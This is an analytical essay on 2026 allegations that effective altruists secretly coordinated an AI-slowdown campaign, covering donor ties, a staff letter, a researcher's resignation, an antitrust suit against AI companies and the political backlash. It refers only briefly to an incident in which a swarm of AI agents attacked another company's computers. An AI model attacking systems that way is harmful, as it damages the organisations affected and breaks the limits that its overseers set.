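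Organisations that test Anthropic's models, advise governments about them or campaign on AI policy could then depend on people whose wealth came from Anthropic. Someone who believes talented researchers can solve alignment in a few years will naturally fund research, while someone who believes only a halt can work will seldom have Anthropic shares to donate. Over time, this could make one side of the dispute much bigger than the other, even if donors made no demands and nobody changed their mind.

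Forum users have suggested that groups whose judgement on AI companies matters most could refuse large gifts from people with a stake in those companies, and that other donors could pay for criticism of the work that AI money supports. Grantmakers could also give sensitive groups several years of funding in advance, with some independent protection against a donor who declines to renew a grant after an unwelcome report. These precautions would protect groups that already have donors, but they wouldn't do much for a new campaign against the companies, which would still have to find its first donor elsewhere.

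## 2026: allegations that a slowdown campaign was secretly coordinated

In the autumn of 2026, several writers alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to frighten the public into accepting an AI slowdown, and had kept quiet about their part in it. The writers took shared donors, employers and friends as signs of coordination, though such ties can bias people's judgement without anyone planning anything. Their accusations concerned the July staff letter, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, and organisations that warn about AI and are funded by people close to Anthropic.

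### A scale of evidence

People use "coordinated" for anything from reading the same blogs to running a secret operation, so it helps to sort the possible findings by how much they would prove:

| Finding | What it means | What could establish it | Covert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared background | People have the same beliefs, friends or former employers | CVs, forum accounts, old talks | No |
| Shared funder | The same donor pays for several groups | Grant lists, tax filings, election records | No |
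| Openly joint action | Groups work together and say so | A letter that names its organisers | No |
| Undisclosed joint planning | People plan something together and conceal who took part | Messages, contracts, a witness who was there | Yes |
| Undisclosed planning with a false public account | They also tell the public something untrue about it | The same evidence, plus the false statement | Yes |

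Planning becomes covert when the people involved keep hiding who took part, or what they were doing, after the result is public. Preparing in private isn't enough, since anyone who organises an open letter drafts it and collects the first signatures before publishing it.

Shared donors are also weak evidence of a secret plan, because AI safety is a small field and a few donors pay for much of it. Suppose an investigator checks two groups for ten kinds of tie, such as a common donor, a former colleague or a gift to the same politician, and each tie has an independent one-in-five chance of existing if there is no secret plan. The investigator would then have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one tie even without a plan. If groups with a secret plan always have such a tie, someone who thought a plan 10 per cent likely should raise that estimate to about 11 per cent after finding one.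 A genuine message setting out the plan might be 200 times more likely to turn up if the plan exists, and finding it would raise the same person's estimate to about 96 per cent.

The absence of such a message is only weak evidence that there was no secret campaign. If one in five secret campaigns leaked within a few months, the lack of a leak would lower the estimated probability of a campaign only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

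### Two earlier accusations

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these fellows could lead politicians to focus on remote dangers and to favour licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Horizon said it didn't use the fellowships to promote particular policies.

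Horizon had named Open Philanthropy as a funder, so Politico had found a shared funder but no secret plan. The connection was still worth reporting, because an office that gets free expertise through one donor's programme may hear less from people who aren't paid to be there, even if every fellow gives honest advice.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. Anthropic had backed that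 law publicly, and Sacks's accusation concerned its motives, so it didn't depend on any secret coordination.

### The letter and its organisers

Wang (2026) makes the broadest of the 2026 accusations in *INVESTIGATION*, published on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claims that a network of donors, nonprofits and political groups used the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over AI policy.

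The letter is the easiest of these to assess, because its organisers named themselves. Wang quotes its statement that it had "organizational support from two independent nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI", and accepts that both groups are separate from Anthropic, OpenAI and the other frontier companies. The people behind it were therefore working together openly. Wang's case for something worse depends on who they are and who has paid them:

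| Person or group | Tie that Wang reports | What the tie supports |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight | An EA Forum account since 2015 and a talk at an effective altruism conference in 2016 | Shared background |
| Hedley | A director in 2024 and 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, to which Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund had given $17.9 million | Shared background, but hardly any connection to Bankman-Fried |
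| Hedley | An adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | Shared funder |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight | Earlier work at the Roots of Progress Institute | Very little |
| Adler | A donation on 22 April to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its money from a group that Anthropic funds | Similar politics |
| Encode AI | Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Shared funder |

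Several of these ties are weaker than they look. The FTX Future Fund collapsed with the rest of Bankman-Fried's business in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director at Longview. Longview did receive the money, but that is not evidence of what Hedley did in 2026.

The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological and economic progress, so it is an unlikely source of a campaign against AI. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a fellow effective altruist. In 2021 Crawford asked EA Forum readers to help him find where the progress movement, to which he belongs, disagrees with effective altruists who worry about extinction. Adler's history better explains his interest in the letter. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, and in January 2025 he said publicly that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development.

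Linking Adler's donation to Anthropic takes more steps. Wang cites federal election records as evidence that Adler gave to a political action committee (PAC), a group that raises money to influence elections. Wang then cites an election-spending tracker as evidence that the PAC depended on Public First, an advocacy group, and Anthropic's announcement that it had given money to Public First. If every step is right, Adler and Anthropic supported the same side in an election. Adler gave three months before the July incident, so the gift can't have been a response to it. Anyone can look up the gift, which makes it an unlikely way to hide a partnership.

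A closer tie between Guidelight and Anthropic dates to 2017, when Amodei hired Hedley at OpenAI and Hedley, by Alexander's account, proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a race. This is good evidence that the two men know each other and have long agreed about racing. That shared view also gives Hedley a simple reason to help with a letter about racing nine years later, whether or not Amodei asked him to.

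Wang also points to two bills in Congress. Two days after the July incident became public, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, cited it when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. Wang writes that both had accepted donations from Anthropic. The website OpenSecrets ranks the company second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among contributors to Obernolte's.

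American law bars companies from giving their own money to a candidate's campaign. OpenSecrets ranks organisations by adding up gifts from their PACs, their employees and owners, and those people's families. The rankings may therefore show that many people at Anthropic like these two politicians, but they don't show that the company paid for a bill. Two days is quick for new legislation, but Lieu had been proposing AI laws since 2023, when he backed a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, and an amended bill must have had an earlier version.

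Wang also overstates what the letter asked for, describing it as a call to slow down although its signatories asked only for the means to do so. Wang gives the number of signatories on 28 July as 1,300, but the count that day was 1,134. Neither error affects the ties between the organisers, but the first matters to the accusation, because a network that wanted to use the letter to demand a compulsory slowdown would presumably have demanded one.

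The letter may still have been planned before the incident. Collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies within a week would be fast, and the organisers may have had a draft ready. Many signatories had worried about automated AI research for years. But preparing a letter in advance isn't covert if the organisers then put their names to it, and the incident that made it urgent happened on OpenAI's computers.

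The public record supports the view that people with shared backgrounds and some shared funders acted together openly. No published message, testimony or planning document shows secret coordination, such as Anthropic's managers telling Guidelight what to write and asking it to present the letter as a staff initiative.

Readers have one fair complaint, which is that the letter named its organisers but not their funders. Encode lists its supporters on its website, so readers could find some of them there, but the letter could easily have included this information in another line.

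### Was Coxon's resignation staged?

Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made his accusation on 15 September, a week after Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. At first he had largely believed the media's account that a programmer had taken a fresh look at his work and become frightened. After following up his son's research into Coxon's past, Goertzel concluded that Coxon was already worried about AI when he entered the industry, and had chosen his moment to go public with help from a network of effective altruists. He called this a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy".

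Goertzel's evidence about Coxon's past is of mixed quality:

- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in technology and politics. Goertzel says it has "reportedly" taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, under a scholarship programme for people interested in the long-term future. Goertzel takes this from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, and its reading of the foundation's filings.
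- Coxon told *TIME* that the AI Futures Project inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work, explaining to the public what the next few years might bring.

Goertzel calls the exact amount of the grant "online gossip", because the records that name individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He is more confident that the programme existed and had millions of dollars to give. The grant is plausible but unconfirmed. A copy of the right tax return could settle the question, because American foundations normally have to list their grants in public returns.

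Even a confirmed grant would prove little about what happened in 2026. It would show that a foundation supported a young man's career four years before he resigned, and before his three years at OpenAI. It would also be a small payment for a stunt. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic. If they were worth only $1 million, the scholarship would amount to about 2 per cent of their value, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up several million. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so he is unlikely to have funded an attack on the company.

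The third item, which comes from Coxon himself, is the best evidence of what he believes. Together with the fellowship, it makes a reasonable case for shared background. This changes how much his resignation should count as evidence about AI. Someone who joins a company without fears and leaves terrified has probably seen something alarming there, but an employee who was already afraid may have seen nothing new. Goertzel is right that much of the public missed this second possibility, though he also grants that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt".

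The weak point in Goertzel's argument is the step from Coxon's beliefs to an orchestrated plan. Goertzel says the timing probably wasn't a coincidence, but he doesn't identify anyone who helped choose it. He also cites 80,000 Hours' advice to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, but that advice was public, and many people followed it without instructions from anyone. Coxon's actions were also rather different from the plan Goertzel describes, because he resigned and denounced his employer and so could no longer change it from within.

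Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes about the industry, gave a very different explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, two days after the announcement. Lambert thought Coxon had been "totally unaware" of what would follow. Other people had left AI companies over safety and attracted little notice, but Lambert wrote that by September the July incident and a run of AI breakthroughs, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, had made the public nervous.

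Lambert had no way of knowing what Coxon had planned, but his explanation accounts for the size of the reaction without assuming a plan. It also weakens the argument from timing, because if the summer's events had made people ready to listen, almost any week in September would have looked well chosen afterwards.

Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him within a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported on 9 September that Evan Hubinger had said Coxon was right. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reported that other safety researchers, including some still at Anthropic and OpenAI, had also backed him. Merchant doesn't believe that AI will wipe out humanity, but he thinks the fear may help the movement against big tech companies.

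The speed of these replies could suggest that Coxon had warned his colleagues, and he may have, since people often tell friends at work that they are about to leave. But the colleagues replied under their own names, and what they said embarrassed their employers. Coxon had claimed that nearly everyone at the two companies saw a decent chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade. If many of them did believe this, some would naturally say so when a hundred million people were reading about it.

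#### The public relations firm

On 24 September the online magazine Pirate Wires reported that Jacob Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any outside organisation, but that "familiar sources" said a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source "who had direct knowledge" said it had also booked Nate Soares of MIRI in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, reposted the magazine's summary on the forum Free Republic.

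These are really three claims, and they would prove different things.

A firm booking Coxon's interviews is unremarkable by itself. Goertzel says Coxon's post reached more than a hundred million people, and anyone whose post suddenly spreads that widely will get more requests than one person can answer. Whistleblowers often have such help. Frances Haugen, who took thousands of internal documents from Facebook in 2021, had professional publicists as well as lawyers. If DEY. began helping Coxon after his post spread, that was ordinary publicity work.

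The claim about Soares would be much more serious if true. If the firm arranged his interviews because it knew Coxon was about to resign, someone had told it, and it used this to put a campaigner for a worldwide ban in front of the same audience. That would be undisclosed joint planning between the firm and whoever informed it. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, and the inference depends entirely on the word "preemptively". Soares had been giving interviews about extinction for a year to promote his book, and the July incident had given broadcasters a new reason to interview him. A dated email about the booking, or an invoice, would be much stronger evidence than the overlap.

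The remaining claim is that Coxon gave a false account of who was helping him. Whether he did depends largely on when he spoke and what he was asked. He resigned on a Tuesday. He told the truth if he said that day that nobody was helping him and accepted help on the Wednesday, but he misled people if the firm was already booking his interviews when he said it. That would count against him even if nobody had planned the resignation. His listeners needed to be able to trust him because his warning relied heavily on his own judgement and his reports of what colleagues believed, whereas Haugen's documents were the same whoever arranged her interviews.

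Coxon had already denied the general charge when he announced his departure, writing that it was "not a marketing stunt". His denial does not settle the question, because he would have had reason to write this whether or not it was true.

Of all the 2026 accusations, this one comes closest to describing covert coordination. It involves a named firm, a named client and an action that records could confirm or disprove, but for now it is an allegation from anonymous sources. Good evidence supports Coxon's shared background with effective altruists, and publicity help is plausible, but no one has established advance planning or a false denial.

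Pirate Wires' investors are a reason to want better evidence for its story, but not to dismiss it. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Pirate Wires*, Mike Solana, a vice-president of the investment firm Founders Fund, started the publication in 2020 with money from the firm and from Peter Thiel. Thiel also co-founded the Stanford Review as a student in 1987. The two publications made similar accusations five weeks apart, which would look like a coordinated campaign by the method Wang applies to Guidelight and Encode. But they might simply have similar politics and have noticed the same events. If that explanation is reasonable for Thiel's associates, it is also worth considering for Moskovitz's.

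### "Independent" groups and their donors

In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Washington Examiner, 17 September), Crozier (2026) alleged that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning about the harms of AI. This general claim is partly true and could be discovered without a leak. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of Anthropic's early investors, have funded a large share of the work on AI risk.

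The quotation marks around "independent" in Crozier's headline suggest that the groups are deceiving people. An organisation can be independent in the sense that no AI company owns it or tells it what to publish, or in the stronger sense that none of its funders would gain if an AI company did well. Many safety groups can claim only the first kind. A group that calls itself independent without saying which kind it means gives readers a better impression than it has earned, and the headline is a fair criticism of such a group.

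The suspicion is less convincing as an account of what the donors want. Donors who were funding alarm to help Anthropic would have been unwise to support MIRI, which wants governments to shut down frontier development, including Anthropic's. Tallinn had money in Anthropic when he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The suspicion makes more sense for groups whose proposals Anthropic could accept, such as compulsory testing or rules that it already follows. Financial interest and sincere opinion might both lead a donor to fund those groups, and the grant alone can't show which mattered.

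The question is sharper in journalism. When a donor funds a reporter's position and has also invested in a company the reporter covers, readers may reasonably wonder whether some stories never appear, a problem that editors cannot fix with a correction. Disclosing the funding, as Justen does in *A guide to the AI tribes*, is a partial remedy because readers can then decide how much to discount the author's judgement, including about people Coefficient Giving supports.

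The finding here is that the groups share a funder. A list of grants, however long, does not show undisclosed planning or a false public account. Showing undisclosed planning would require evidence that, for example, a donor had told several groups to release their warnings in the same week and asked them not to mention it. Showing a false public account would require evidence that a group had denied taking money it had taken.

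The critics are right to worry that donors can shape a field without giving any instructions, and their case is stronger when they describe the influence that way. If they call it a secret campaign, people may look for secret orders, find none, and conclude that the money doesn't matter.

### What Alexander's reply answers

Scott Alexander published *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* on 15 October, after Goertzel and Crozier had made their accusations and two weeks before Wang's appeared. It answers the claim that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, which is closer to Sacks's accusation than to those three. Alexander describes three versions of the claim. In one, the warnings are advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. In another, they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular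 version, the aim is regulatory capture, with the warnings leading politicians to decide that only a few large companies can be trusted with something so dangerous.

Alexander's first argument is that experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and her colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 per cent of those surveyed wanted safety research to have higher priority. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, but company marketing is unlikely to explain the results.

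Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio both began warning the public in 2023, while LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander adds that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. That is misleading about Hinton, who worked at Google for about ten years and left to speak freely, as Alexander notes a few lines earlier. Hinton's case still supports the argument, since he became more outspoken after Google stopped paying him.

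Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013 and worrying about an arms race in 2017, years before he had a company to promote. By Alexander's account, Amodei also led a faction at OpenAI that cared about safety and usually lost to one that cared about business. This is strong evidence that he didn't make up his fears to sell Claude. Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be very stupid, because a company that tells everyone its product might kill them risks driving away customers and getting shut down by governments.

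These arguments refute the claim that the companies invented the danger, but a company could still profit from warning about it. Economists call alliances between sincere and self-interested people "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists believed that drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers sold more when the shops were shut. Amodei could have been a Baptist in 2013 and both by 2026. To find out whether Anthropic has used its fears to capture regulators, one would have to look at the rules it supports and who benefits from them, rather than at when Amodei first warned of the danger.

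Alexander's evidence has little bearing on whether advocates planned events together. People who have feared the same thing for ten years might well plan a campaign, and might hide it. Goertzel's accusation even requires Coxon's fear to be old and sincere. But Alexander does offer a simpler explanation for the similarity the accusers noticed. Hundreds of researchers who already believed that AI might kill everyone watched a swarm of agents attack another company's computers, and many of them said the same thing at about the same time.

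## The alleged company pact, and who drove the backlash

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic claim that a run of similar public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among the companies to improve their competing products more slowly. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the United States, and they seek a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December, so their claim remains an allegation.

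The plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. In a textbook cartel, oil companies agree to pump less so that the price goes up. The plaintiffs argue that AI companies can cheat customers similarly by holding back quality, because subscribers then pay for a worse model than competition would have given them.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares some of the fear behind the slowdown. He said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety. But Amodei thinks competition punishes careful companies, while the plaintiffs think it keeps companies responsible.

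### An agreement made in public

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely mainly on these statements:

| Date in 2026 | Statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
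|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff sign a letter about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination was already taking shape |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes that companies coordinate, and asks for a waiver | The offer |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agree with Amodei | The acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption | The companies knew the legal risk and went ahead |
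| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | The companies were already working together |

To win under section 1, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Similar public statements are not enough, because competitors can legally watch each other and make the same choice. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that regional telephone companies had conspired to stay out of each other's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for staying out. Since then, plaintiffs have needed to describe facts that make an agreement plausible before a judge will let the case continue. Evidence of private contacts between rivals can help, as can behaviour that would make no business sense for a company acting alone.

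The staff letter could help with the second kind of fact. If competition discourages every company from slowing down alone, a company that does slow down may be counting on its rivals to join it. But the plaintiffs sued only six days after Amodei's essay, which left hardly any time for anyone to slow down or for subscribers to lose anything. The July incident at OpenAI had also given each company its own reason to be more careful.

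Lehane's statement is better evidence because it confirms direct contact. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI, for instance by sharing ways to test models. None of the statements in the table specifies how much the companies would slow down, when they would start, or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" also sounds more like agreement with an opinion than acceptance of a contract.

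Speaking openly is not by itself a defense for the companies. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how Valassis and its main rival could end their price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. The FTC used a broader law than section 1. Section 1 doesn't cover an invitation that nobody accepts, so the plaintiffs in Buist have to show that somebody did accept. They also have to show that the companies had settled on something definite enough to call an agreement.

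### Why Amodei asked for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei called some of the coordination he proposed between companies "legally challenging". He wanted the American government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety ...".

He had good reason to ask, because an agreement between the market leaders to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a "naked restraint", an agreement that does nothing except limit competition. Courts normally condemn these without asking whether they did any good. The companies would want a court to apply the "rule of reason" instead and examine the agreement's purpose and its effect on competition.

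An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Antitrust law also covers agreements that aren't about prices. In 1969 the government sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

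Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This appeals to him because no company would lose customers by being careful. The plaintiffs complain that customers would then be unable to punish a slow company by switching to a competitor.

Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules, but added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" to start "the work of providing this confidence". That work could just mean letting in outside evaluators, which OpenAI can do alone. The plaintiffs take the two men's statements as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. That is unfair to Amodei, who was asking permission for talks he still hoped to arrange, since people who ask for permission are usually trying to stay within the law. The charge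 is more reasonable against OpenAI, which had been working with two rivals for weeks without a waiver.

Officials were hostile to the idea. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, but they wanted safety talks and proposed a way to structure them.

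In October the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies sought a "broad exemption" to pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much bigger request than Amodei's waiver for certain conversations, and it deserves more suspicion.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, which would suit a proposal for shared safety tests. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that limit competition. Another thought regulators shouldn't weigh safety against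 competition at all. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies have more room to work together on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Antitrust law also affects the rationalists' argument about stopping alone. Scott Alexander's Plan C needs the careful companies to agree with each other to pause just before superintelligence. Without government help, that is legally the riskiest proposal. A company that simply stops, as SURA's supporters want, has no antitrust problem. Geoffrey Irving's conditional pause is harder to classify because it includes a public offer to rivals, which the FTC might treat as an invitation to collude, as it did in Valassis. A pause required by law avoids the problem. So does campaigning for one, because American courts generally let competitors lobby together, even for laws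 that would restrict competition.

### What the case could show about the movement

The plaintiffs are suing four companies and no effective altruist or rationalist organisation, and they don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. If they win, they will have shown that rival companies made an illegal agreement, but not that Open Philanthropy, Guidelight or anyone else outside the companies arranged it. A loss wouldn't clear the advocates either, since a judge might just find the statements too vague.

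Their account of an agreement made in public is also hard to reconcile with the theory of a secret campaign. The companies talked privately for some weeks, but Lehane acknowledged the talks within three days of Amodei's essay. On the scale of evidence used for the earlier allegations, private work that the participants soon acknowledge doesn't count as covert.

If the judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, probably including messages about the July letter and the talks Lehane mentioned. Those messages could show whether managers helped to plan the letter or whether staff and the two nonprofits organised it themselves. So far, people on both sides of that question have had only biographies and donations to argue from.

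### The administration attacks effective altruism

While the companies were asking Washington for help, senior officials were attacking the movement that many of their safety staff came from. In mid-September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay dominant in AI. The White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission.

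President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy". He also asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, if strongly enforced, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question challenges the view that the warnings are a business strategy, and Ferguson's suspicion that the companies wanted regulation because it would protect them. Regulation might protect the companies if it were mild and ruin them if it were strict, so the accusation depends on which rules they were asking for.

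The administration had its own reasons to resist a slowdown. It feared losing ground to China and worried that slower AI progress could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted. Forlini describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider public concern before that concern led to legislation. The movement's makeup makes it an easy target. In its 2024 survey, 70 per cent of members leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, and the average age was 32. Neither the administration's motives nor the movement's makeup shows whether AI is dangerous.

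In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's attacks began. The attacks may have had little to do with the increase, because people were hearing about Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay in the same weeks.

People sympathetic to AI safety addressed different parts of the accusation. Alexander argued in October that the companies hadn't invented the danger to make money. Tyler Johnston had already tried to find out who was attacking the movement and why so many attacks had come at once.

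### Johnston investigates the accusers

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic, argues that people close to the AI industry were promoting much of the backlash. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and criticises them when they break their safety promises. He grants that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

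He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the accusations. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, whose evaluators Amodei wanted inside the companies, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had long made versions of these arguments, but all nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

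Johnston traced many of the busiest accounts to a few overlapping groups:

- the White House
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies
- Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with links to the industry
- Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't reveal its donors
- the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House

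He also found heavy posting by people with no known links to the industry, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few critics were on the left and thought the fears were industry hype.

The method has a selection problem because Johnston chose which accounts to study by searching for posts that attacked AI safety. He can describe what those accounts did, but he can't work out what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. Well-known accounts are also easier to find and connect to a funder than the thousands of obscure ones that may have been saying the same thing.

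The rise after 8 September is also weak evidence, because everyone was posting more about AI. Suppose a group of commentators writes 1,000 posts about AI in an ordinary week, and 50 are attacks on effective altruism. If the group writes 10,000 posts after Coxon's announcement and 500 are attacks, the number of attacks has risen tenfold without any planning or increase in hostility. A rise in the *share* of attacks would be stronger evidence, but even that could happen because effective altruism was suddenly in the news.

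A stronger study would start with a list of accounts chosen before the resignation, some with industry ties and some without, and compare how each group's posts changed. The researcher could also look for identical wording, or for the same link appearing on many accounts within minutes. The study would ideally run the same checks on people who supported Coxon. They must have posted more that week as well, and many of them share employers, friends and funders, so treating a jump in posts and common funders as proof of a campaign would mean concluding that both sides ran one.

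Johnston comes close to accepting this when he writes that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is a fair reply to people who thought they had exposed the safety movement by tracing its funding. But the evidence against the movement fell well short of showing secret planning, so similar evidence against its accusers doesn't prove much.

Some of the joint action Johnston describes is public. Political groups exist to spread messages, and Andreessen Horowitz pays for some of that work. The White House publicly shared the Pentagon's slogan. The claim of a concerted campaign goes further if it means that these groups told apparently independent commentators what to post. Johnston suspects that somebody may have planted certain tabloid articles, based on how they look. This is weaker evidence than the statements from anonymous sources that a publicity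 firm was booking Coxon's interviews.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported pacing while other parts of the AI business paid people to oppose regulation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early donor to Leading the Future. This makes an industry-wide plan unlikely, though a smaller group within the industry could still have had one.

Payment records or messages could settle the matter. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it must report its donors and spending to federal election officials, and those reports might show a payment to a commentator or marketing firm. Alliance for the Future can keep its donors private, so a lack of records is weaker evidence that no payments were made.
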